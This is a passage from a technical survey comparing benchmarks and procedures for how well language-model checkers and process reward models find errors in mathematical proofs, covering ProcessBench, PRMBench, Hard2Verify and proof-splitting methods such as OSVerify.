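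The grading standards also differ. The Open Proof Corpus uses a lenient pass mark of five points out of seven, while *Right Is Not Enough* requires every step to be valid. The 50% share of sound reasoning in *Right Is Not Enough* and the higher shares for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 therefore reflect different standards as well as different models and problems.

In *Right Is Not Enough*, a solution can be labelled flawed for errors that don't affect its answer. In one published example, a station changes its password every week, choosing at random among the three passwords not used the week before. Password A is in use in week 1, and the task is to find the probability that it is in use again in week 7. The solution works through the weeks one by one with a correct formula and gets 61/243, which is right. It then derives a general formula as a second check but makes two sign errors, one in the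 formula and one in evaluating it, which cancel out. The annotators labelled the solution flawed, so a judge that passed it would count as having missed a flaw.

A single grade also can't show whether a judge rejected a flawed proof for the right reason. Checking that requires a benchmark with labels for individual steps, such as *Hard2Verify*.

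## How well checkers find the marked error in benchmarks

To test whether a checker finds the faulty step, researchers need solutions in which that step is already marked. They can have experts mark the errors that occur naturally in model-written solutions, but this is slow, and experts often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. Alternatively, they can have a language model insert errors into correct solutions. They then know the position and type of each error in advance and can produce thousands of cases cheaply.

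Inserted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones, though. A correct solution of x² = 4x rewrites it as x(x − 4) = 0 and gets 0 and 4. If a model replaces the factoring with a division by x and changes nothing else, the next line, "so x = 0 or x = 4", no longer follows from the line before it. A checker may notice this mismatch without seeing why the division is invalid. A solver who really made this mistake would have concluded only that x = 4, so there would be no mismatch to notice.

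### Natural errors in ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench from errors that models made naturally. They had twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families solve problems from GSM8K (grade school), MATH (competitions) and two olympiad collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution. The team gave them reference solutions because they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same label. The team discarded solutions that never got three matching labels. About 30% of solutions were discarded during annotation.

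This left 3,400 cases, half of them with the right final answer. Of those 1,700 right-answer solutions, 521 contain an error, which leaves only 1,179 sound cases. The share of right-answer solutions with an error rises from 7 in 200 for GSM8K to 259 in 500 for Omni-MATH.

In one case, the task is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then gets cos 28° by using the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign. The right answer is 152. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, found the error by testing the identity at θ = 30°, where the two sides have opposite signs.

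Some of the balanced F1 scores for first-error detection from 2024 were:

| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM from *Math-Shepherd* | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B as critic | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
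| GPT-4o as critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview as critic | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini as critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that PRMs typically do worse than general language models given a simple critic prompt. This is true of the best critics, most of which are much larger than the PRMs or reason at length before answering. At equal size, PRMs do better. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.9 as a critic, while the PRM the team trained from it on PRM800K scored 56.5.

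The open critics also benefited from a majority vote over eight readings. With a single reading, in which the model always picked its most probable next word, QwQ-32B-Preview's average fell from 71.5 to about 49, below the PRM trained on PRM800K. Always picking the most probable word may work badly for reasoning models, so the loss of voting may not explain the whole drop.

The scores also don't show how a checker fails. On Omni-MATH, Skywork-PRM-7B located the error in 14.0% of flawed solutions and accepted only 41.9% of sound ones, so it often reported an error, but mostly in the wrong place. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, used as a critic, located the error in 19.0% of flawed solutions and accepted 96.3% of sound ones, so it rarely reported an error at all. Gadetsky and colleagues likewise found that their language-model judge was worse at locating errors than at recognizing sound solutions, and that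 it located fewer errors on harder problems.

### Newer PRMs on ProcessBench

PRMs have since improved a great deal. The Qwen team's largest, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B from early 2025, scores 78.3. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8 for a PRM with 14 billion parameters and 74.3 for one with 4 billion. Scores for these PRMs no longer fall as problems get harder, with the larger one scoring 74.7 on GSM8K and 75.3 on Omni-MATH.

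For each step, their PRM reads the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the step itself and the later steps. It then writes an analysis of whether the step agrees with what came before, whether later steps use it reasonably, whether it serves the task and whether it is valid in itself. The PRM ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect, so it is close to a step-level critic.

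A checker that reads ahead may accept a faulty step because later steps use its result correctly. In the x² = 4x solution, step 3 uses x = 4 correctly, but the division in step 2 is still invalid. The step-by-step prompt in *Right Is Not Enough* guards against this by basing the verdict only on the earlier steps.

The best scores have improved slowly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, still lists the Qwen team's PRM as the best overall in its comparison, although its own method does better on the MATH part. The 4-billion-parameter model that Fan and colleagues trained on outcome labels reached 85.2. None of these scores matches the 87.9 that o1-mini reached in 2024 with only a prompt.

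### Inserted errors, type by type

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests which kinds of error PRMs miss. The team had GPT-4o insert a specified type of error into correct solutions from PRM800K. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. A typical case has about 13 steps, two of them wrong, and the first error comes around step 8. The team checked a tenth of the cases by hand and judged over 92% of the changes correct.

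A checker labels every step, and its score is a weighted sum of two ordinary F1 scores, one with errors as the positive class and one with sound steps. Random guessing gets 50. In the table, the second column is the average of 14 open PRMs, and the last is the result of human readers:

| Inserted error | 14 open PRMs | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 14-billion PRM from *GPRM* | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
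| Redundant steps | 50.5 | 50.4 | 69.5 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 52.9 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 81.7 |
| Missing prerequisite | 54.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 81.6 |
| Rule from another domain | 56.3 | 72.2 | 75.4 | 81.3 |
| Contradiction between steps | 58.1 | 71.1 | 76.1 | 85.0 |
| Subtly altered statement | 59.5 | 71.2 | 75.2 | 82.1 |
| Plainly false statement | 61.5 | 73.7 | 80.3 | 84.8 |
| False statement made confidently | 64.2 | 78.6 | 82.6 | 86.1 |
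| All categories | 57.7 | 68.2 | 74.6 | 83.8 |

(The overall scores also include a category of alternative sound solutions, which most checkers accept almost without fail.)

The most important row for logical gaps is the missing prerequisite, where the solution leaves out a premise or condition it needs, for example by dividing by x without establishing that x is not 0. Even the best PRM in the table scores about 16 points below people on this row. A checker can often recognize a false statement from the statement alone, but to notice a missing condition, it has to work out what the step requires and then see that the solution never supplies it.

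PRMs appear even worse at detecting redundancy, but this is partly because of how errors are defined. A redundant step is true and harmless, so it counts as neutral in PRM800K. Zheng and colleagues treated neutral steps as correct when they trained their PRM, so it should accept redundant steps. In PRMBench, Song and colleagues also define circularity narrowly, as a kind of redundancy in which the reasoning returns to an earlier step, so the scores don't measure how well PRMs catch a proof that assumes its own conclusion.

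PRMs do better on contradictions, such as a solution that derives "n is even" in line 4 and "n is odd" in line 14. The Qwen team's large PRM scores 71.1 on these, and the newer PRM scores 76.1. However, inserted contradictions may be easier to find than natural ones, for the reason given above. Some PRMs may also have an advantage because their training on PRM800K could have included the original, correct versions of the solutions.

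Many of the open PRMs accept most steps, including wrong ones. ReasonEval-7B recognized 95.5% of sound steps but only 21.2% of wrong ones, and RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B recognized 95.0% and 13.0%. Prompted models had a milder form of the same bias. An experimental Gemini 2.0 model with built-in reasoning recognized 89.0% of sound steps and 49.8% of wrong ones. This model and o1-mini had the highest overall score in the original study, 68.8, though o1-mini was tested on only a 394-case sample. The Qwen team's large PRM scored nearly as high, at 68.2.

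Song and colleagues also had seven PRMs choose among eight solutions to each problem. The PRMs' success at this was essentially unrelated to their scores on PRMBench. The PRM from *Math-Shepherd* scored 47.0 on PRMBench, worse than guessing, yet it picked right answers slightly more often than the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which scored 65.5.

### Recent olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify

The solutions in ProcessBench come from fairly weak models, and nine-tenths of its problems ask for a definite answer. Pandit and colleagues designed Hard2Verify to be closer to current use. It has 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from 2024 and 2025 competitions. Most of the problems are open-ended. The models divided their solutions into steps, 1,860 in total, and a team of 52 annotators graded them all. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and was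 followed by three more rounds of review.

Annotators mark a step as wrong if it contains a mistake, applies a theorem whose conditions don't hold, makes an unsupported leap or builds on an earlier wrong step. If a proof omits a whole case, no existing step contains the mistake, so they mark the conclusion as wrong. They marked 780 steps as wrong in total. A solution is sound only if every step is, and only 42 of the 200 solutions are sound. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only four sound solutions out of 72.

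Each checker faces three tasks: to judge every step, to judge the whole solution (which fails if any step does) and to name the first wrong step. The balanced F1 scores include:

| Checker | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
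| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B falls from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on the same task here, and Llama-3.3-70B falls from 58.0 to 2.5. The problems here are harder, the solutions come from stronger models that make subtler mistakes, and the annotators demand more justification. The results don't show how much each difference contributes to the drop.

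The PRM's exact score is also imprecise. Pandit and colleagues tuned the PRMs' thresholds on 100 of the 200 solutions, and the published rates are consistent with a test on only 100 solutions, of which 18 were sound. Each sound solution therefore changes the acceptance rate by more than five percentage points, but this is far too little to explain a drop of 41 points.

The weakest prompted checkers fail because they call nearly every step correct. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98.4% of the correct steps but caught only 10.1% of the wrong ones. GPT-4.1 accepted 98.2% and caught 14.1%, while GPT-5 accepted 94.4% and caught 78.7%. Checkers therefore differ far more in how many errors they catch than in how many correct steps they accept. Models that are better at solving hard problems tend to rank higher as checkers, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker may need some minimum of this ability.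 Giving a checker the solution doesn't seem to make up for lacking it, since Dekoninck and colleagues found that reference solutions barely helped their judges.

ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B showed such leniency when it accepted the two olympiad gaps mentioned earlier. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took an equality at one point to mean that the polynomials were identical, the checker did not mention the generalization. By the same logic, x² and 4x would be the same polynomial because they are equal at x = 4.

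Claude Sonnet 4's argument by cases about a real number α = m + β covers odd m with β between 2/3 and 1, but omits even m with β between 0 and 1/3. It also cites its theorem without specifying the value of n, though each sentence looks reasonable by itself.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also checked their own solutions. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right as a solver. This is only mildly encouraging, because a checker that accepted every step would get exactly the same share right as the solver. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. This may be because Gemini's errors were harder to find, not because it was worse at checking its own work, since GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions.

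### Right verdict, wrong step

GPT-5 scores 89.5 on whole solutions and 69.7 on first errors. Part of this gap comes from the prompts, because the whole-solution verdicts come from a prompt that asks for a judgment on every step, while the first-error scores come from one that asks directly for the earliest wrong step. Pandit and colleagues also derived the first error from the step judgments, which allows a fairer comparison. The counts below follow from their published rates:

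| Checker | Flawed solutions rejected | First flag on the marked step | Share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 148 of 158 | 107 | 72% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 126 of 158 | 81 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 143 of 158 | 81 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93 of 158 | 38 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64 of 82 | 23 | 36% |

Even GPT-5, when it correctly rejected a solution, first flagged a step other than the marked one more than a quarter of the time. Sometimes a checker wrongly flags an earlier step, or misses the original mistake and flags a later step that depends on it. Either way, it gets full credit for its verdict on the whole solution.

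A judge might reject the x² = 4x solution because step 3 doesn't explain why 4 is the largest solution. The verdict would be defensible, but a solver who acted on this criticism would add a sentence to step 3 and keep the invalid division.

Some of these misses are less serious than they look. Trained mathematicians often disagree about where an error is, so a checker that flags the neighboring step may have found the same flaw. The first three experts agreed on the error's location in only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions kept in ProcessBench. But this disagreement can hardly explain the PRM's 36%.

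Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report a similar pattern. Without access to the later steps, a checker located the first error in 49.2% of cases, flagged the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. When it could also read the later steps, it flagged the wrong step in 15.7% of cases.

### One question or many

In Hard2Verify, 12 of the 23 prompted models got a higher balanced F1 on first errors when they judged every step than when they answered the direct question, and 11 got a lower one. Judging every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6.

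Pandit and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit from judging every step because they have to look more closely at each one. Their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest another explanation, since its whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. With the direct question, it accepted 22 of the 42 sound solutions and located 83 of the 158 errors. When it judged every step, it accepted 34 sound solutions and located 81 errors.

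Seed-OSS-36B also became more lenient, accepting 41 sound solutions instead of 37 but locating only 32 errors instead of 48. Perhaps asking for the first error implies that there is one. If so, asking for a verdict on each step would help models that had been finding errors where there were none and hurt those that were already too lenient.

Step-by-step instructions don't always make a model more lenient or more accurate. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* tested several prompts for whole-proof verdicts, and a step-by-step prompt caused the largest drop in performance, 27.3% for GPT-5.2. The paper suggests that models may have missed how a proof's overall structure resolves an apparent local problem.

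*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) found that prompts optimized for either ProcessBench or Hard2Verify transferred poorly to the other. Its prompt for Hard2Verify tells the model to be more critical. A developer who picks a prompt by its benchmark score may therefore mostly be matching how strict that benchmark's annotators were.

### Frontier critics in 2026

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, tested newer models on Hard2Verify. They left out ProcessBench because its solutions are much shorter than the reasoning they wanted to study. Their prompt asks for a list of specific defects, each with a severity rating and the steps it affects. The balanced F1 scores for judging every step were:

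| Checker | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 69.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is far below the 83.1 that Pandit and colleagues reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the newer model is probably not worse. The new prompt tells models to leave out vague criticism, which makes it easy to leave a doubtful step unflagged. Claude Opus 4.6's results fit this explanation, since 81.7% of the steps it flagged were wrong, but it caught only 62.5% of the wrong steps.

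GPT-5.4 was also tested with the original prompt and scored 85.3, practically the same as GPT-5's 85.8. The team estimates a margin of error of about three points for GPT-5.4 and three to seven points for other single models. So several versions of improvement in OpenAI's models did not measurably raise the score on this test, though stronger models have appeared since.

Cheaper models came close to this level by working in groups. Three runs of the open model gpt-oss-120b each listed defects, then discussed them under the direction of a fourth run. This raised balanced F1 to 82.3, 13 points above the best single run. Most of the gain in such groups came from pooling the defects. In several of the groups tested, flagging every step that any member had flagged did about as well as a discussion. A majority vote scored 9 to 26 points below the discussion because members seldom flagged exactly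 the same step.

Researchers have also used Hard2Verify to test methods that divide up proofs, among them those of Barkallah and colleagues and Nie and colleagues.

### When the label is wrong

The plateau in OpenAI's scores may partly reflect errors that the annotators overlooked, since finding one counts as a false alarm. Zheng and colleagues warn that ProcessBench may contain wrong labels, especially for olympiad problems. They discarded solutions unless three annotators agreed, which removes many doubtful labels but probably also removes the solutions whose errors are hardest to judge.

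The most direct evidence of label errors is the manual check by Huang, Tang and colleagues mentioned earlier, which used proofs from IMO-GradingBench. Among the rejections they checked that the labels counted as false, 9 of 20 by GPT-5, 8 of 10 by Gemini 3 Pro and 10 of 20 by GPT-5-mini identified real critical errors. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much weaker model, only 1 of 20 did, and 18 of its objections were nonsense. Label errors therefore lower the scores of strong checkers most, and make the gap between strong and weak checkers look smaller than it is.

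Huang, Tang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks, including Hard2Verify, are no longer reliable for the best models. However, they audited only IMO-GradingBench, and they were reviewing rejections made by their own method, so they had some interest in finding those rejections justified. Hard2Verify went through more rounds of review and may have fewer wrong labels.

PRMBench has labeling errors of its own. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic checking, estimates that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. Song and colleagues filtered out low-quality PRM800K solutions before inserting errors, but some of the steps they treat as sound may still be flawed. In their hand-checked sample, up to 8% of the inserted changes were also incorrect. These flaws may be one reason why people score only 83.8 on the benchmark. If so, the newest PRM's score of 74.6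 is closer to the practical maximum than it appears.

A few wrong labels can noticeably change a checker's score on a small benchmark. GPT-5 rejected six of the 42 solutions labeled correct in Hard2Verify. If three of those six contained errors, its balanced F1 on whole solutions would be about 93 instead of 89.5. This much uncertainty makes ranking GPT-5 against GPT-5.4 pointless, but it does not change the finding that Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 28.2, misses most flawed proofs.

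## Whole proofs or parts, compared with the same model

A checker that reads a proof in parts may beat a whole-answer judge only because it runs on a better model. Researchers ruled this out in four sets of experiments from 2025 and 2026 by having the same model check the same mathematical proofs under different procedures. The procedures that divide a proof usually call the model more often, so a gain could still come from the extra calls rather than the division.

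### Rereading a proof and dividing it

Since checkers differ mainly in how many errors they catch, Huang, Tang and colleagues looked for procedures that catch more. All of their procedures use the any-flag rule, but the model reads the proof in one of three ways:

- Repeated readings: the model reads the whole proof several times, independently.
- Fixed chunks: a program cuts the proof into chunks with a set maximum number of lines. The model reviews each chunk in a separate request that tells it to concentrate on those lines.
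- Progressive halving: the model reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. A proof drops out after the first round in which a reading finds an error.

With n rounds, halving takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 readings. The main setting has three rounds, so up to seven readings, and a minimum size for the pieces. A proof with an obvious blunder needs only one reading, while a long, sound proof needs all seven.

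The baseline is one reading of the whole proof. GPT-5-mini's results on 300 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, where only solutions with full marks count as sound, were:

| Procedure | Sound proofs accepted | Detection rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole reading | 92.3% | about 68% | 0.780 |
| Progressive halving, up to seven readings | 85.7% | 84.2% | 0.849 |

The 68% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. With halving, the model caught about 17 more of every 100 flawed proofs but also rejected about seven more of every 100 sound ones. Across all 1,000 benchmark solutions, balanced F1 rose from 0.768 to 0.833.

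These figures alone don't show that dividing the proof helps, because a judge that misses a third of the flawed proofs and rejects few sound ones will gain in balanced F1 from almost any increase in strictness. Reading the whole proof repeatedly also makes the judge stricter, so it is a fairer comparison. The score rose steadily with the number of whole readings, but halving did better for the same amount of computation, here and on two other test sets. Letting GPT-5-mini think for longer used computation less efficiently than either method.

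A majority vote over whole readings, by contrast, barely changed the score. If a model notices an error in only three of ten readings, a majority vote misses it, but the any-flag rule catches it because a single flag is enough.

Fixed chunks gave less consistent results. They helped when they were small enough, but the size of the gain depended on the test set. Checking in fixed chunks also takes as much effort for a proof with an obvious error as for one with a subtle error.

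Halving may reject fewer sound proofs than it seems to. The team checked 20 of GPT-5-mini's supposedly false rejections by hand, and half of them pointed to a critical error that the human graders had missed. If that sample is typical, halving wrongly rejects closer to 7% of sound proofs than 14%. This doesn't hold for weak models, which generally rejected more sound proofs under halving and more often raised nonsensical objections.

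Because the labels were unreliable, the team also tested the checkers in a loop in which Gemini 3 Pro writes a proof, checks it and revises it. They hand-graded its proofs for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Without checking, it scored 13 points out of 42. It scored 17 when it read the whole proof twelve times per check, and 22 with halving, which used about a quarter fewer tokens than the repeated readings. This evidence is weak, because four of the five points between the two checkers come from one problem. On another problem, the score fell from 6 to 4 with either checker.

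### Stating what each part assumes

Cutting a proof at line breaks leaves its assumptions where they were, perhaps several pages before the step that needs them. Barkallah and colleagues instead have a model rewrite the proof in the block format described earlier, in which each block states its premises and its conclusion. The full procedure, from May 2026, has four stages:

1. The model rewrites the proof as blocks, with instructions not to repair anything. Further calls compare the blocks with the original. If they find a discrepancy, the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts, and then continues with the last version.
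2. The model checks each block in a separate call.
3. In a further call, which the team calls the calibrator, the model compares the reported errors with the original proof. It drops those that come from the rewriting and matches the rest to places in the original.
4. The team repeats this up to eight times and applies the any-flag rule to each step.

A solution to problem 6 of the 2024 olympiad shows how this can help. An early proposition proves that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses the proposition as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. That does not follow, since the set {1, −2} contains no number together with its negative, yet its elements have different signs. The rewritten proof puts the exact wording of the proposition next to the argument that misuses it, and the model caught the error when it checked that block.

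The baseline is a whole-answer judge that uses the same model and must also say where the errors are. Barkallah and colleagues compared the two on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Material | Model | Blocks compared with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | 200 competition solutions with labeled steps | GPT-5.4 mini | Both find about 90% of the wrong steps in eight runs, but blocks produce 28% fewer false flags per proof |
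| ArxivMathGradingBench | 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected | GPT-5.4 mini | Blocks find more of the errors and produce fewer other flags |
| FirstProofGradingBench | 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, with 24 errors | GPT-5.5 | Blocks find 66% of the errors in one run, the judge 54% |

On Hard2Verify, the block procedure's clear advantage is in locating errors. In judging whether whole proofs were correct, it caught many more flawed ones, but its rejections were not consistently more precise.

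The research papers are ones whose authors later posted a corrected version with a note such as "Lemma 4.1 has been corrected", and the checker reads the version before the correction. This is a realistic test, but the notes list only the errors that the authors noticed and mentioned, so any other real error a checker finds counts as a false flag. A flag counts as correct anywhere inside the right theorem, even if the objection is different. Under a stricter rule for matching locations, the block procedure's lead was larger. The lead also held for the smallest and largest versions of GPT-5.4 on a subset of 35 papers. (The paper's main text gives the benchmark's size as 100 papers, but the appendix on their selection ends with 35.) Both procedures still missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

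The third benchmark uses the FirstProof project, in which mathematicians pose problems from their own research and referee the proofs that AI systems produce. A checker gets credit only if it describes the same defect as the referees. The difference between 66% and 54% is only about three errors out of 24, and GPT-5.5 was used to match the descriptions. The team examined eight matches credited to the block procedure and disagreed with two, which is enough to make the result uncertain. Precision was practically equal, at 77% for the blocks and 76% for the judge.

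In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) asks for even more explicit reasoning. The model splits the proof into single deductions and tries to write each one out in detail, reaching the same conclusion by the same argument. For each deduction, it must list what is taken from the proof, the outside results needed and the routine facts used. For example, one step in the standard proof that √2 is irrational goes from "a² is even" to "a is even". The proof has already shown that a² is even, and the outside result is that every integer with an even square is even. Each outside result needs a proof or a precise source.

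Every step starts as open. It becomes verified once its written-out version is complete, and flawed only if the model can name a false statement or an invalid inference. The model then investigates the alleged flaw again and reopens the step if the objection fails. The procedure accepts a proof when every step is verified. It rejects the proof when the second investigation confirms a flaw, or when five consecutive attempts to continue make no progress.

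Sun tested this on 21 proofs of FirstProof problems, of which 11 are sound and 10 flawed. All procedures used GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting. A checker got credit for a flawed proof only if it also identified a faulty step. The averages over three runs were:

| Procedure | Sound proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, plain prompt | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
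| Whole proof, in the Codex agent | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Sentence by sentence, in the Codex agent | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Full procedure, in the Codex agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The full procedure caught every flawed proof, one more than going through each proof sentence by sentence and commenting in ordinary prose. But it also wrongly rejected one more sound proof, so it was no better overall. The set is too small for either difference to mean much.

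The flawed proof that only the full procedure caught came from Aletheia, Google's mathematics agent. It relies on the rule that when one space covers another in k layers, a quantity called the Euler characteristic is k times as large for the upper space. This is true for finite structures, but the proof applies it to an infinite one. The other procedures repeatedly accepted the proof. The full procedure requires support for each outside result, and this one has none.

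Even here, the perfect score is fragile. Sun ran the procedure ten more times on a shortened version of the proof, and it accepted the proof once. When it did flag the faulty step, it gave the wrong reason, that the step contradicts something established earlier. That isn't a flaw in a proof by contradiction, which is supposed to reach a contradiction.

The three sound proofs the model rejected all depend on unwritten conventions. Two divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix, and the model objected that the stated conditions allow zeros there, though experts in the field assume there are none. The third treats certain groups as groups of matrices, which experts also take for granted. The model accepted this proof once Sun supplied the missing assumption and a sketch of the reference solution.

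A much simpler method did better than all four procedures. Sun gave Gemini 3.1 Pro whole proofs and told it to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" instead of asking whether each proof was correct. Gemini judged all 21 correctly. Sun suspects that its training included online discussion of the FirstProof problems, which is possible, but GPT-5.4 could have had the same advantage. Sun discarded runs whose logs contained references to FirstProof material, which removes answers found by searching the web but not those learned in training. Because both the model and the wording changed, we can't tell whether the prompt, the model or leaked material made the difference. Still, the result makes it hard to argue from these 21 proofs that research mathematics requires a step-by-step procedure.

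### Checking each alleged error

A checker that looks harder for errors will also report more errors that aren't there. OSVerify (Nie and colleagues, October 2026) deals with this by separating the search for possible errors from the decision about whether each one is real.

The model splits the solution into two parts at a suitable point, then splits each part again unless it is already a single unit. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole solution, two halves and four quarters. The model lists possible errors in each piece, always with the full solution in view. For each error, it must quote the passage, explain what is wrong and say how this affects the result. The model is also prompted to report any doubtful step that the proof depends on but does not justify. On Hard2Verify, this produced about 3.4 alleged errors per solution.

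In the second stage, the model receives the problem, the full solution and one alleged error. It decides whether the error is substantial, minor or not real, and the prompt warns that wrongly confirming an error is worse than missing one. The model votes 16 times on each alleged error, and the solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any one of them receives:

score = max over alleged errors e of (votes for "substantial" on e) / 16

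If three alleged errors receive 3, 15 and 6 votes, the score is 15/16. With a threshold of 14/16, the checker rejects the solution because of the second error, and the votes for the other two have no effect.

The main baseline is 16 votes on the whole solution by the same model, with the share of votes for rejection as the score. The team set the threshold for each method so that false rejections stayed within a limit, and then compared detection rates. They used three sets of problems: Putnam100 (university competition problems), Hard2Verify, and FirstProof-Eval, which contains 94 solutions to FirstProof problems. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, the detection rates at each limit on false rejections were:

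| Benchmark | Method | None allowed | Up to 5% | Up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | Whole-solution votes | 0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| | OSVerify | 0% | 70.4% | 77.9% |
| | OSVerify, trained | 85.8% | 89.6% | 92.3% |
| Hard2Verify | Whole-solution votes | 60.9% | 69.2% | 75.6% |
| | OSVerify | 83.2% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| | OSVerify, trained | 82.4% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | Whole-solution votes | 29.5% | 35.9% | 48.8% |
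| | OSVerify | 50.4% | 58.0% | 60.8% |
| | OSVerify, trained | 57.8% | 62.3% | 62.7% |

More votes would not have rescued the baseline. When the team raised the number from 16 to 64, its detection rate at the 5% limit went from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and stayed at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. (These figures come from a single set of votes, so they differ slightly from the table.)

OSVerify also helped GPT-5-mini. On Putnam100, it caught 82.9% of the flawed solutions at the 5% limit, while whole-solution votes caught 58.1%. On FirstProof-Eval, the rates were 60.0% and 42.6%. The gain was small on Hard2Verify, where whole-solution votes already caught 82.9% and OSVerify caught 85.7%.

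In the trained version, only the second stage changes. The team collected 1,687 alleged errors. If the solution was sound, they labeled every alleged error as no reason to reject it. If the solution was flawed, the model voted five times with access to the reference answer, and the alleged error counted as substantial if it received at least three votes. They discarded the rest. The model then practiced on these examples without the reference answer and earned a reward for each correct verdict. Training did not improve results on Hard2Verify, because the second stage was already confirming an error in nearly every flawed solution where the first stage had found one, and it can't confirm errors that the first stage never proposed.

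The jump from 0% to 85.8% on Putnam100 is impressive but calls for caution. The sound solutions in that test are official ones, while the flawed ones are failed attempts by language models. Much of the training material also comes from Putnam problems, so the model may have learned partly to accept solutions written in the official style. On FirstProof-Eval, whose problems were not used in training, the gain at the 5% limit was only about four points.

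The strictest column, which allows no false rejections, also depends on very few cases. Each benchmark has 35 to 50 sound solutions, so the 5% limit allows one or two false rejections. When the limit is zero, one convincing false objection to a sound solution can ruin the result. This is why untrained OSVerify can score 0% in one column and 70.4% in the next. With GPT-5-mini, its detection rate on FirstProof-Eval with no false rejections was 33.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.5 points when the team resampled the votes.

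The table probably overstates how well both methods perform, since the team chose each threshold on the same solutions it used for scoring. In a separate test, they set the thresholds on 100 other sound Putnam solutions. With a target of 5% for sound solutions wrongly rejected, OSVerify rejected 2 of 50 sound solutions and caught 45 of 58 flawed ones (78%). Whole-solution voting could not meet that target without accepting everything. With a target of 10%, voting caught 17 flawed solutions and OSVerify caught 47. So OSVerify's advantage doesn't depend on choosing the thresholds on the scored solutions.

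Nie and colleagues also reexamined the labels in Hard2Verify and relabeled five of the 42 solutions marked sound as flawed. An expert confirmed the changes. One of these solutions includes the false claim that if a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, then every cut must run all the way across it. A square with one rectangle filling its top half and two side by side in its bottom half is a counterexample. This confirms that the benchmark contains label errors that make good checkers look too strict.

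### The any-flag rule under a strict limit

The same experiments seem to contradict Huang, Tang and colleagues' finding that the any-flag rule raises balanced F1. When Nie and colleagues applied the rule to 16 readings of each whole proof, its detection rate was 0% on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval with both models, even when they allowed 10% false rejections.

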